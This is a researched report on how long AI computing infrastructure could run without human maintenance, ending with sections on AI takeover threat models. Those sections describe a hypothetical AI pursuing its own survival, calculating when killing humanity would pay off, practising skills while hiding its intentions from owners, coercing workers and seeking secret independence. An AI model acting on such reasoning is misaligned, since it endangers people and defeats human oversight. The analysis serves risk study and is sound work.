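Software can also move work to another site before the first one fails. Copying a terabyte of model weights over a 10-gigabit network link takes about 13 minutes. Moving work is one of the most valuable things a remote operator could do, but it only works while the network is up and another site has suitable hardware and power to spare.

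### Shedding load and running cooler

When software turns off some servers to save fuel and reduce heat, the cooling equipment's power use can fall by a larger percentage than the servers'. A fan's power use rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a fan at 70 per cent of full speed moves about 70 per cent as much air with about 34 per cent of the power.

Load shedding can also save a grid. Cutting 1,500 megawatts of load might have contained the 2003 blackout in Ohio. The utility could have done this with commands alone if it had enough remotely controlled breakers. An AI with access to a control room could order such a cut within seconds. It could also plan the next day's generation and update old settings, such as the fixed exports from Spain to France. It could not push coal into a bunker or restore pressure in a gas pipeline.

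The servers that stay on will wear more slowly if they run cooler. The Arrhenius relation, which has the same temperature term as Black's equation, gives the ratio between the rates of wear at two temperatures:

rate when hot / rate when cool = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_cool − 1/T_hot)]

E is the activation energy, which measures how sensitive the process is to heat, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. The temperatures are in kelvin, so 85°C is about 358 and 65°C is about 338. A common assumption for E is 0.7 electronvolts. Cooling a part from 85°C to 65°C then gives

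exp[(0.7 / 8.617 × 10⁻⁵) × (1/338.15 − 1/358.15)] = exp(1.34) ≈ 3.8

That wear process would run about 3.8 times more slowly. This factor depends heavily on the activation energy, ranging from 1.8 at 0.3 electronvolts to 6.8 at 1.0 electronvolts.

The part as a whole may last less than 3.8 times as long. If this process causes half of all failures and temperature doesn't affect the rest, the total failure rate falls to 0.5 + 0.5/3.8, or 63 per cent of what it was. The mean time to failure then rises by a factor of only 1.6.

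Software can cool a chip by limiting its power. Suppose a chip runs at 85°C with coolant at 35°C. To reach 65°C, it has to be 30 degrees warmer than the coolant instead of 50, so its power has to fall by 40 per cent. If the voltage changes along with the chip's speed, power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so the chip would run only about 16 per cent slower. The real slowdown would be larger, because chips use some power whatever their speed.

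Many failures have little to do with steady temperature. Flash memory wears out as software rewrites it. Solder joints crack when they repeatedly warm up and cool down, so the number and size of temperature swings matter more than the average temperature. Loose connectors, power surges, cosmic rays, manufacturing defects, firmware bugs and trees falling on power lines can all stop a cool machine. Humidity, salt and dust also cause corrosion.

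### Spare servers and on-off cycles

Servers kept off as spares wear more slowly, and *Carbon and Reliability-Aware Computing for Heterogeneous Data Centers* (2025) builds this into a model of when to use each server. Its formula counts hours of running instead of calendar age:

S = exp[−(t_on/ψ)^β]

Here t_on is the time the server has spent running, ψ is a typical lifetime that depends on how hard the server works, and β sets how sharply wear increases with use. For example, if ψ is ten years and β is 3, 88 per cent of servers survive five years of running and 37 per cent survive ten. If the servers ran only half the time, the share surviving would take 20 calendar years to fall to 37 per cent.

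The formula assumes that a server doesn't age while it is off, which is too optimistic. Xie and Li note that repeatedly switching servers on and off can increase hardware failures, so leaving spares off for months at a time would be better than rotating them every day. An operator could start each spare briefly twice a year to test it, refresh its flash memory and install updates. The site also has to supply a little power to the small controller in each spare that receives the command to start.

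### Running separately from the grid

Islanding means running part of a grid, or one site, separately from the rest. It could keep a data centre running through a wider blackout if the site has its own hydroelectric station or solar panels, and equipment that can set the voltage and frequency by itself.

It is safest to separate a power station from the grid before problems develop on the grid. If a 20-megawatt hydroelectric station is exporting most of its output when the connection opens, the turbine suddenly has too little load and speeds up. Its gates take several seconds to reduce the flow of water, and by then the turbine may have tripped. A remote operator could avoid this by reducing the station's output until almost no power flows through the connection, then opening the breaker.

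A small island is also much more sensitive than a large grid. Suppose that a single 10-megawatt turbine with an inertia constant of 3 seconds supplies a campus on a 50-hertz system. If software turns off 1 megawatt of servers at once, the formula for frequency gives an initial rise of

50 × 1 / (2 × 3 × 10) ≈ 0.8 hertz per second

At that rate, the frequency would rise by one hertz in just over a second, so the software would have to start and stop servers in small steps. If used carefully, the servers could also help balance the island, because software can change their power use faster than water gates can move.

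A solar-powered site that draws 20 kilowatts day and night uses 480 kilowatt-hours a day. If its panels produce 15 per cent of their rated power on average over the year, it needs at least 133 kilowatts of panels, and more to get through the winter. It also needs 320 kilowatt-hours of battery storage to run through a 16-hour winter night. If software cuts the load to 5 kilowatts after sunset, the same battery lasts four such nights without a recharge.

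### Beyond the reach of a command

In each of the cases below, software can work around the problem for a while, but the physical job remains.

| Problem | What a command can do | What still needs hands |
|---|---|---|
| Clogged air filter | Run fewer servers, speed up other fans | Change the filter |
| Empty diesel tank | Save data and shut down in order | Refill the tank |
| Blown fuse | Use another power path, if there is one | Replace the fuse |
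| Tree on a power line | Disconnect the line and reroute the power | Lift the tree off |
| Coolant leak | Close valves and stop the affected racks | Mend the pipe and refill it |
| Debris on a dam's intake | Use less water or another turbine | Clear the screen |
| Loose part in a server | Move the work elsewhere | Reseat the part |

Each workaround also uses up backups or spare capacity that later ones may need. A second power path can replace the first only once, and each server that takes on extra work has less capacity left for the next failure. Like the unrepaired pair of pumps, a site under good software control can look healthy until it has used its last backup.

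Better diagnosis wouldn't change this. Wen and colleagues train Google's HardwareDx partly on whether each machine passed its next test after a repair. Without technicians, the system would get no new evidence about which physical repairs work, even as the machines aged and started failing in new ways.

A remote command can also cut off the access needed to reverse it. In October 2021 a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. Engineers lost their usual remote access too, so some had to travel to the sites, and the outage lasted about six hours. At an abandoned site, a mistake like this could be permanent. An operator could reduce the risk with a second network link, installed before people left, or with controllers that undo a change unless they receive confirmation within a few minutes.

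### Three abandoned sites

The table gives rough estimates, based on the figures so far, of how long three different sites would keep any computing running. The estimates are this report's own, and nobody has tested them.

The column for existing controllers assumes they keep the settings people left. The next column assumes an AI without robots has full control of the site's equipment and prepares well, but can't control the wider grid.

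| Site | First limiting failure | Existing controllers | AI without robots | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-megawatt campus on the grid, with diesel back-up | Fuel runs out after the grid fails | 18 hours to 8 days | 5 days to 6 weeks | How long the grid lasts |
| Campus with its own hydroelectric station | Turbine stops and needs hands to restart | 2 weeks to 6 months | 1 to 11 months | Share of turbine stops that a command can clear |
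| 20-kilowatt site with solar panels and batteries | Inverter or battery fails | 2 to 16 months | 5 months to nearly 3 years | Failure rates of the inverter and battery |

The estimate for the grid campus assumes that the grid lasts six hours to four days and that the tanks hold enough fuel for half a day to four days at full load. The existing controllers keep every server running until the fuel is gone. An AI could cut the load to a tenth as soon as the grid failed and run one or two generators at a time, which would make the fuel last about ten times as long. Alternating between generators could also keep each one within its 300-hour limit between oil changes. In either case, the grid could last weeks longer in a region with large dams.

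The hydro estimate starts from the 5 per cent forced outage rate of stations with crews. If repairs take three days on average, that rate means a breakdown about every 57 days of running, or every 114 days if repairs take six. At 57 days, a quarter of sites with one turbine would lose it within about two weeks. At 114 days, a site with two turbines that needs only one would last nearly six months on average. The AI column assumes that a command can clear half of these stops, which doubles the times. If commands could clear nine in ten, the turbines would last ten times as long as with the existing controllers, and the campus's cooling would probably fail first. A badly blocked intake could stop every turbine much sooner.

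For the solar site, the estimate uses Marqusee and Stringer's figures of 13,500 hours for a central inverter and 10,000 for a large battery. A site that needs both would last about eight months on average, and a quarter of such sites would fail within about ten weeks. If the site had four independent sets of equipment, any one of which could power part of it, some part would keep running for about 16 months on average. The figures in the AI column are again based on the assumption that commands can clear half the faults.

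The solar figures could be much too low. For the orbital data centre, Turyshev assumes 0.015 failures a year for each power converter and 0.04 for each battery module. At those rates, one of each connected in series would run for 18 years on average before either failed. But the rates are design targets for specially built equipment, and they leave out planned replacements. Marqusee and Stringer's figures better represent ordinary equipment on the ground, but they may include faults that a restart would fix.

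The hydro and solar estimates could also be too high, because they use failure rates from maintained equipment. The top of each range is the least certain, since by then the equipment would have gone a long time without service.

Chips are not the first limit at any of the three sites. Even at IBM's average crash rate, about half the AI servers in a fleet would still work after 33 months. The solar site lasts longest but is by far the smallest. Its 20 kilowatts would run about four of those servers, and only if the batteries could power them overnight.

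## Robots and hired people as substitutes for maintenance crews

Changing a filter, reseating a loose part and clearing a dam's intake all require a robot or a person to move and grip things. Robots already do some of this work at staffed sites. In 2026 most maintenance robots inspect or carry things, and those that make repairs are mostly in trials or laboratories. Hired people can do much more, even with little training, and an AI could direct them remotely.

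### What maintenance robots do now

The table covers the main kinds of maintenance robot. Operators have published very little about how long these robots run before needing repairs, which is the most important figure for an abandoned site.

| Job | Stage | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving racks and tracking stock in data centres | Routine at several Meta sites | Move some robots between buildings |
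| Patrolling and inspecting data centres | In use at some large sites | Confirm faults, make the repairs |
| Swapping network cables, reseating parts, restarting servers | Trials | Supervise the cabling robots, do the difficult cabling |
| Cleaning optical connectors | Laboratory prototype in 2024 | Take over when cleaning fails |
| Replacing disks | In development in 2023 | Most of the replacing |
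| Inspecting power lines and substations | Routine | Set up many of the robots, make the repairs |
| Working on overhead wires | In use on a small scale | Bring the machine to the site, control its arms |
| Carrying bins in factories with humanoid robots | Small commercial deployments | Nearly all other factory work |

Meta's trials provide the best evidence on repair robots in working AI data centres, though the details come from WIRED's interviews with current and former workers rather than from published measurements. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises the trials. Meta has been testing two two-armed robots on network cables at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. More than a year later, they were still slower than technicians and worked under supervision. Meta is also testing an arm that switches servers off and on. At its Ohio campus, it is testing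 a machine for jobs such as reseating parts, which TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* compares to a scissor lift with a robotic arm.

One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could do up to 80 per cent of the work in some roles. An abandoned site would have nobody to do the rest, which would probably include repairing the hardest faults.

Even the robots in routine use need a fair amount of help. Meta's inventory robots have trouble with corners and loose cables, and their cameras can't distinguish a green indicator light from a red one. Workers complain about how long the robots take to recharge. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't do the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems need, according to TechRepublic. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and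 demos, but no provable working solution."

Microsoft's researchers have concentrated on network links. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes what technicians do when a link fails. They first reseat the transceiver, which works surprisingly often. If the fault returns, they clean the transceiver and the end of the optical fibre. After that they replace the transceivers and the cable, and finally the network card or switch.

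The team built one robot that reseats transceivers and another that cleans them. In a few minutes, the cleaning robot detaches the fibre, photographs its end, cleans whatever is dirty and reassembles the connection. It inspects eight fibre cores in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. If it can't get the connection clean, it alerts a person. The robots covered only the first two steps of a technician's routine because the team was not yet trying to lay new cables.

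Hong and colleagues rate data-centre automation from Level 0, where technicians do everything by hand, to Level 4, where robots make every repair without supervision. They placed their own work between Levels 2 and 3 and thought full automation was many years away. Microsoft's *CRAFT*, a page on the group's later work, describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 system, the generation before GB300. In another experiment, one arm parted a tangle of cables with a chopstick-like tool while a second arm inserted a transceiver. These demonstrations suggest that robots could in principle handle dense cabling. Microsoft calls the success rate for inserting connectors high but gives no number.

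Other data-centre robots mainly look for faults. Angelo (2026) reports in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* that four-legged robots now guard some of the largest data centres in the United States. Xie and Li tested an inspection robot in a working data centre in 2023. People still had to deal with the robot's errors, recheck some equipment and replace faulty parts. They could control the robot remotely through a virtual-reality headset, and an AI could in principle use the same controls.

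Robots do much better when engineers design the equipment for them. Large tape libraries have used robots for decades to fetch cartridges of a standard shape from fixed shelves. Network equipment is much less uniform. Hong and colleagues count tens of transceiver designs in large data centres, which differ in the shape and stiffness of the end that a technician grips. They expect many small specialised robots to work better than a humanoid, partly because human fingers are poorly suited to tightly packed cables.

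Inspection is also the most common job for robots on the power grid. Many utilities photograph their lines with drones, and some use wheeled or four-legged robots in substations. LineScout, a robot developed by the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, rolls along live high-voltage wires and can tighten bolts or make temporary repairs to broken strands. A crew has to put it on the wire, and an operator controls it from the ground.

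In 2024 West Japan Railway introduced a two-armed machine, mounted on a crane, to trim branches and paint supports along its overhead lines. An operator in the vehicle below controls the arms. An AI could perhaps learn to do this, but people would still have to refuel and service the vehicle. Line crews still have to remove fallen trees in rough country and restring the wire.

Humanoid robots are further from doing maintenance work, although a few are in commercial use. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* describes Agility's Digit robots carrying bins at a car-parts factory at roughly the cost of human labour. Figure, another maker of humanoids, reported in 2025 that its robots had run for about 1,250 hours loading metal parts at a BMW plant, and that the forearm was the part most likely to fail. That is only about 52 days of continuous running, and it is a vendor's account of one repetitive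 task in a staffed factory.

### Robots that repair robots

Robots add motors, joints, cameras and batteries, all of which can fail. At an abandoned site, other robots would have to repair them. This could in theory create an endless chain of repairs, but whether it does depends on how much work the robots need. If each hour of robot work causes r hours of robot repair, and the site itself needs W hours, the total is

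W / (1 − r)

The total stays finite as long as r is less than 1. Turyshev's orbital cluster would need 560 to 700 hours of robot work a year, including repairs for 1.2 major robot failures that take 8 to 20 hours each. That makes r between about 0.01 and 0.04, so unplanned robot repairs add very little. Even a robot that needed 20 hours of repair for every 100 hours of work would increase the total by only 25 per cent. Only extremely unreliable robots would spend too much of their time on robot repairs.

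However, the site must always have enough working robots to repair the broken ones. If it has n robots and needs at least k, and each is available a fraction a of the time, the chance that enough are available is

A = Σ C(n, j) · a^j · (1 − a)^(n − j), for j from k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j robots out of n. In Turyshev's example, a cluster has four robots and needs any two of them. Each robot is available 95 per cent of the time, so at least two are available 99.95 per cent of the time, and the cluster is short of robots for only about four hours a year.

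The formula assumes that the robots fail independently, and Turyshev calls the result optimistic because they may share software, tools, rails and power. A faulty update could stop all four at once. Turyshev therefore recommends robots of different designs, along with rails, winches and tow points that still work without power. Fixed arms should be able to repair mobile robots, and mobile robots should be able to bring parts to fixed arms.

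The 95 per cent figure also depends on repair. A robot that runs for 19 weeks on average and then needs a week of repairs would work 95 per cent of the time. Without repairs, four such robots would be down to one in less than five months on average. If any two working robots could repair the others, it would take about 14 years on average to get down to one, which couldn't repair the rest alone. A shared fault that stopped all four robots once every five years on average would reduce the 14 years to less than four.

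Those 14 years would also take about 150 repairs. If each repair used one part and the store held 20, the parts would run out in about two years. The robots could then take parts from broken robots, but each time they would have one robot fewer. Better robots would postpone this problem, but only a factory that makes robot parts would solve it, and the factory's machines would need maintenance too.

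Some repairs will also be too difficult for the robots. The orbital cluster has about 400 robot operations a year. If the robots complete 99 per cent of them, including retries with other tools and robots, they leave four unfinished each year. At 99.9 per cent, they would leave one unfinished every two and a half years. Turyshev sets 99.9 per cent as the minimum for a first cluster and still plans for a visiting spacecraft, and ultimately people, to deal with what is left. Even at that rate, a thousand such clusters would leave 400 jobs unfinished each year. On an abandoned site, unfinished jobs would accumulate, and a dropped part that blocked the robots' rails could stop all further repairs.

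### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when robots could take over all of this work. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. They debate self-sufficient AI, which would have to mine materials, make chips and build robots as well as maintain what already exists. That is much harder than keeping one data centre running from a store of spares.

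Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about why humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main limit is cognition, as it was for self-driving cars. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so better AI could be used in many existing robots. Cotra expects training on a wide range of physical tasks to produce general skills, much as training on varied text did for language models.

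Lee accepts that AI may be clever enough within ten years but thinks robot bodies will not be good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just the right force to pick up a delicate object. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised a related argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robots lack the sensors to record what skilled hands feel, so AI has little data to learn from. Collier also gave the usual reply that robots could use other sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for cameras that see less well than human eyes.

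The data-centre evidence gives each side some support. Microsoft's robots insert connectors by measuring force, without anything like a human hand, and a specialised gripper can outperform fingers among dense cables. But a gripper designed for transceivers can't change a pump seal, so a site would need many kinds of gripper. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. An AI that inherited today's infrastructure would have to work with the existing machines until it could replace them.

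Lee's second objection is about durability and repair costs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not be worth buying for most jobs. Lee's example is Starship, whose simple delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years before Lee wrote. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still far from common. Lee suspects this is partly because of maintenance costs and low profit margins.

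Cotra asks whether we should simply extrapolate production once robots are good enough. If companies made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled output every year, they would have built about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13. That is compatible with Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a good prototype to at least 100 million robots. Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about when to start counting. Durability also matters more as the fleet grows, because 10 million robots that each needed a weekly repair would require about 1.4 million repairs a day.

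Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of workers who knew how to set up particular machines and avoid particular problems would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these jobs because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

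Cotra's reply is strongest for maintenance work that people record. Google could train HardwareDx, for example, because its technicians log their repairs. A small utility may have no similar record of how its oldest transformer behaves in cold weather. Trial and error is also risky on equipment with no replacement, since one failed experiment could destroy it.

Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might find an alternative to robot maintenance crews by directing people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades.

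So far, the evidence from maintenance work seems closer to Lee's position. After more than a year of trials, a company with a strong reason to automate still had slow, supervised robots on one of the more repetitive jobs in a data centre. This is weak evidence about the next ten years, because most of these robots lacked the general physical intelligence that Cotra expects. Lee says that Waymo's cars handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining cases would take. Over the next few years, Cotra and Lee would both watch the number of humanoids, their abilities and the quality of their hands, and Lee would especially watch their cost and how easily they can be repaired.

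### People with cameras and earpieces

An AI that can't get good enough robots might use people instead. Cotra describes a halfway stage in which people without specialist skills wear cameras and earpieces while an AI directs their work. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he doubts that people would put up with it.

Companies that rent space in other firms' data centres can already order "remote hands", a service in which an on-site technician follows their instructions to reseat a part or replace a cable. An AI with money and an account could order the same service. HardwareDx prescribes repairs that technicians carry out. In *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (Sheera, 2026), a Meta worker complained that the company now wants "smart hands" who can follow AI instructions, instead of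 people who think independently. Meta's spokesman said that it needed more workers, not fewer.

Instructions can't replace every skill. Almost anyone could reseat a memory module by following spoken instructions, but line workers in the United States typically spend about four years as apprentices, partly because climbing, splicing and working near live wires take practice, and a mistake can kill. An AI could explain how to align a heavy pump, but the helper would still need the strength, the tools and a feel for when a bolt is tight enough.

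The earpiece also depends on the network. A long blackout would drain the batteries at most telecommunications sites and could cut off the helpers when the AI most needed them. Written procedures and some training beforehand would reduce this risk.

### How many helpers

Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough to sustain an AI population, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. They differ partly because Cotra is describing a future economy, much more automated than today's, in which those thousands would work alongside millions of robots. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people. Lee replies that if a thousand human bodies were enough, an AI could manage with robots that broke down every week by repeatedly repairing them.

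The number also depends heavily on what the helpers have to keep running. A 10-megawatt campus with its own hydroelectric station would need about 15 people to keep an electrician, a mechanic and a server technician on duty at all times. The campus would hold about 2,000 of IBM's AI servers, and at IBM's average crash rate some 40 would crash each month, which the server technicians could probably handle. Another ten people might look after the dam and turbines. These 25 people could keep the campus running until an essential spare part ran out. At the same ratio, a thousand people could look after 40 such campuses, totaling 400 megawatts.

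This count does not include the people who supply the helpers with food, medical care, fuel and transport, so an isolated group would have to be considerably larger or have a large store of supplies. The number of workers needed also depends on the type of power station. A modern gas-fired station may have only 20 to 40 employees, but it needs a working pipeline, while a nuclear station typically employs several hundred people.

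Geography increases the number further. Suppose an AI maintains 10,000 kilometres of high-voltage line. At the outage rate assumed earlier for such lines, it would have to arrange 50 repairs a year. If each takes six people three days, the repairs amount to 900 days of work, or about four full-time jobs. But each repair needs six people at once, and if the lines cross a large country, a single crew could take days to reach a fault. Ten depots with six people each would need 60 workers, most of whom would be waiting most of the time. They could trim trees between repairs, and the trimming would probably take more labour than the repairs.

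Lee makes the same argument about the whole economy. If an AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. Other people have to climb poles or move through crawl spaces to connect fibres. Even if robots do 99 per cent of each job, the last 1 per cent requires people in a great many places.

Making replacement parts takes far more people than installing them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has more than 80,000 employees, and it buys machines, chemicals and wafers from many other companies. The United States alone has roughly 120,000 electrical line workers. These people serve the whole economy, so an AI that needed chips and electricity only for itself could do without many of them. But it couldn't cut every workforce in proportion to output, because a chip factory making a tenth as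 many chips would probably still need much more than a tenth of its staff.

Thousands of helpers could plausibly keep a limited set of data centres and power stations running for a few years using existing spares. With present technology, replacing worn-out chips, transformers and turbines indefinitely would take at least hundreds of thousands of people, and Lee's tens of millions is quite believable once the mines, transport and farms are included. Cotra wants researchers to map which steps in AI production still need people and track how the total changes, which would give these estimates a much better basis.

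## What dependence on maintenance implies for an AI without robots

If everyone who maintains an AI's computers, power lines and power stations died, the AI would soon stop working. Some writers therefore argue that an AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason not to kill people. The argument is good, but it applies to only one kind of catastrophe.

### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises:

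1. The AI runs on hardware that needs continual upkeep.
2. That upkeep needs hands of some kind.
3. At present, nearly all of those hands belong to people.
4. Without those people, the AI would lose power before it could build anything to replace them.
5. An AI with long-term aims would foresee this, and it would have to keep running to achieve those aims.

If all five are true, the AI has a reason not to kill or disable the people who sustain it until it can do without them.

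The evidence for the first three is strong. The fourth compares how long the AI could keep running with how long it would take to build a maintenance force. A typical grid would fail within hours or days, but a well-prepared AI without robots might keep a site going for between five days and nearly three years, depending on its power supply. However long its power lasts, an AI that controls no robots cannot build its first one unless it can remotely control a factory able to assemble one from parts already in place.

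The fifth premise, about the AI's goals, relies on instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would want some of the same things, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal. People who fear that AI will kill everyone usually rely on the same idea, since it explains why an AI might want to remove anyone who could shut it down. According to the dependence argument, an AI could have this motive, but killing everyone would be self-defeating for now because the AI still needs people to maintain the infrastructure it runs on.

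### Four objections

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, makes this argument in a blog post responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which compares losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died, nobody would run the power stations, replace broken parts or make chips, so the AI would have destroyed the system that sustains it. The post puts the lifetime of GPUs at five to seven years, which is probably too short, but the power would fail long before the chips did.

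AI Impacts accepts that a sufficiently capable AI might work out how to do all of this by itself, but argues that the AI couldn't be confident without testing its skills. Good robot hands wouldn't be enough, because most people have good hands and still find it hard to learn particular skills.

If an AI needed 200 skills that it had never tested, and had a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at each, the chance of succeeding at all of them would be 0.99^200, or 13 per cent. This assumes only one attempt at each, but the AI could often try again as long as the power stayed on. The reply is therefore most convincing for jobs that the AI must get right in the first few days, such as keeping its electricity supply going. It is less convincing for making chips, because existing chips would give the AI years to learn.

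A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, doubted that there was any human know-how a future AI could not recover if it could see and handle things as well as people do. Cotra and Lee had the same disagreement about tacit knowledge.

The AI could also practise first. AI Impacts thinks people would notice, since seeing that an AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid is much easier than telling whether it is lying about its goals. But noticing may not help much, because the practice would look like ordinary business. In an early 2026 post, Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because this would be faster and cheaper. An AI could then learn most of the necessary skills with the encouragement of its owners, who would see what it could do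 but not how it intended to use those skills.

The AI might also force or persuade skilled workers to keep working until it has learned their jobs. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need all the relevant people to cooperate, and they live in many countries and may have very different beliefs. How difficult this is depends on how many people the AI needs. Cotra and Lee discuss this number partly because it affects the risk of a takeover. Cotra argues that once thousands or hundreds of people are enough, a few coerced workers or willing defectors become a serious concern. An AI that needed the whole chip industry would be in a weak position, but one that only wanted to keep a single campus running for a few years might need about 25 workers, along with the people who supplied them.

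The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that the dependence argument would then fail, but so would much of the usual case for expecting an AI to kill everyone, because that also assumes long-term goals. It admits that some danger would remain, since some people kill others and then themselves. A person could also instruct an AI to do as much harm as possible, and the AI would then need to survive only until it had finished.

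A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it leaves out how an AI would try to solve these problems, and so misses obvious partial solutions. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long. The criticism is fair, because an AI could gain weeks or years with the measures already described, such as saving fuel and copying itself to other sites.

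### Why an AI might not wait

An AI would not need its own chip factory before killing everyone, as long as it was confident of getting one before its existing chips ran out. Waiting until it was fully independent would reduce the risk of running out of chips, but in the meantime people might shut it down or somebody might build a rival AI that took control first.

Suppose that an AI has a probability s of surviving in the long run if it acts now. If it waits n years, it can do without people and its probability of surviving rises to s′. In each of those years, there is a probability h that people or a rival AI stop it. Its chance of survival is better if it waits when

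(1 − h)^n × s′ > s

Suppose an AI would have a 5 per cent chance of surviving if it acted today, and a 95 per cent chance if it acted in ten years without having been stopped first. If its risk of being stopped is 10 per cent a year, waiting gives it a 33 per cent chance of survival, which is better than acting now. If the risk is 30 per cent a year, waiting gives it less than 3 per cent, and acting now gives it a better chance. The two options are equal at a risk of about 25 per cent a year. These figures are invented, but they show that dependence on human maintenance restrains an AI least when it expects to be stopped soon.

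Rival AIs could make people safer or put them in more danger. *One does not simply replace the humans*, another post that makes the dependence argument, says that building robots and factories in secret would take a long time. Other AIs would appear in the meantime, and some of them would defend people. But these rivals would also make waiting riskier for a dependent AI, which might lead it to act sooner.

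The post also argues that an AI whose goal is to save humans is just as likely as one whose goal is to kill them. A commenter replied that this may be true of goals an AI pursues for their own sake, but that the greater worry is an AI that kills people as a means to some other goal.

Instead of attacking or waiting passively, an AI could earn money, rent servers in many places and pay its own bills, which would reduce its risk of being shut down. An AI that did this would have an interest in keeping human society going, at least while paying people remained cheaper than replacing them.

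### Cotra's self-sufficient AI

According to Cotra, AI would stop depending on human maintenance once there was a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra notes that this resembles a working definition of artificial general intelligence proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

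Whether an AI meets the definition depends on what people have built as well as on what the AI can do. An AI might be clever enough to run power stations through robots, but if people still did that work by hand, it would have no robots in place when those people died. Cotra sees this as an advantage of the definition, because forecasters have to say how quickly companies would put such an AI to use.

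At first, the AI could run more copies of itself on the same chips by using more efficient software, but it would eventually need its own mines, chip factories and new power plants. Over longer periods, it would have to replace scarce materials, deal with pollution from its industry and protect itself against events such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

Cotra argues that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would be "taking themselves down with us". But Cotra does not treat this as a reason to delay safety work. AIs could take over and stay in control while people still did essential physical jobs, or they could become self-sufficient by deceiving or coercing people into building what they needed. Cotra also expects a period when nobody is sure whether AI still needs people, because robots do most of the work and a few people do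 odd jobs that may or may not be essential.

The definition is unclear about how much an AI could build after everyone had died. A strict reading requires the robots and factories to exist already, while a looser one requires only enough working equipment to build the rest before that equipment wears out. An AI could reach the looser threshold much earlier. Cotra's mention that an AI without enough robots might find "a creative solution" suggests the looser reading.

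Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and sensing. Yamakawa concludes that complete independence could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though human help could shorten this considerably. That is far longer than the decade or so Cotra expects, but the evidence behind it is weak. Yamakawa rated the difficulty of each technology by prompting language models to score it from 1 to 5, and the prompt defined level 5 as a problem that might take over a century.

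Yamakawa argues that while an AI still needs people to maintain it, they can ask for something in return, so they might deliberately delay its independence to keep this advantage. Yamakawa warns that if the AI was meant to go on existing, the delay could make its relationship with people more hostile. It might then try to become independent in secret.

### RAND's four requirements

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from a different direction. They asked whether an AI that tried to wipe out humanity could succeed, using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, summarises the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The AI would need four things:

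- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The last requirement is that the AI keep working after society has begun to collapse, because it would have to find and kill the survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Isolated communities would cut themselves off as soon as they saw what was happening. But once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down," according to the RAND report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

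This strengthens the dependence argument in one respect. AI Impacts could say little about an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, but even that AI would need to run until it had finished its task, which might take months. An AI without robots on an ordinary campus with diesel back-up would probably lose power within six weeks of the workers' deaths, and it would have few ways to reach a remote village.

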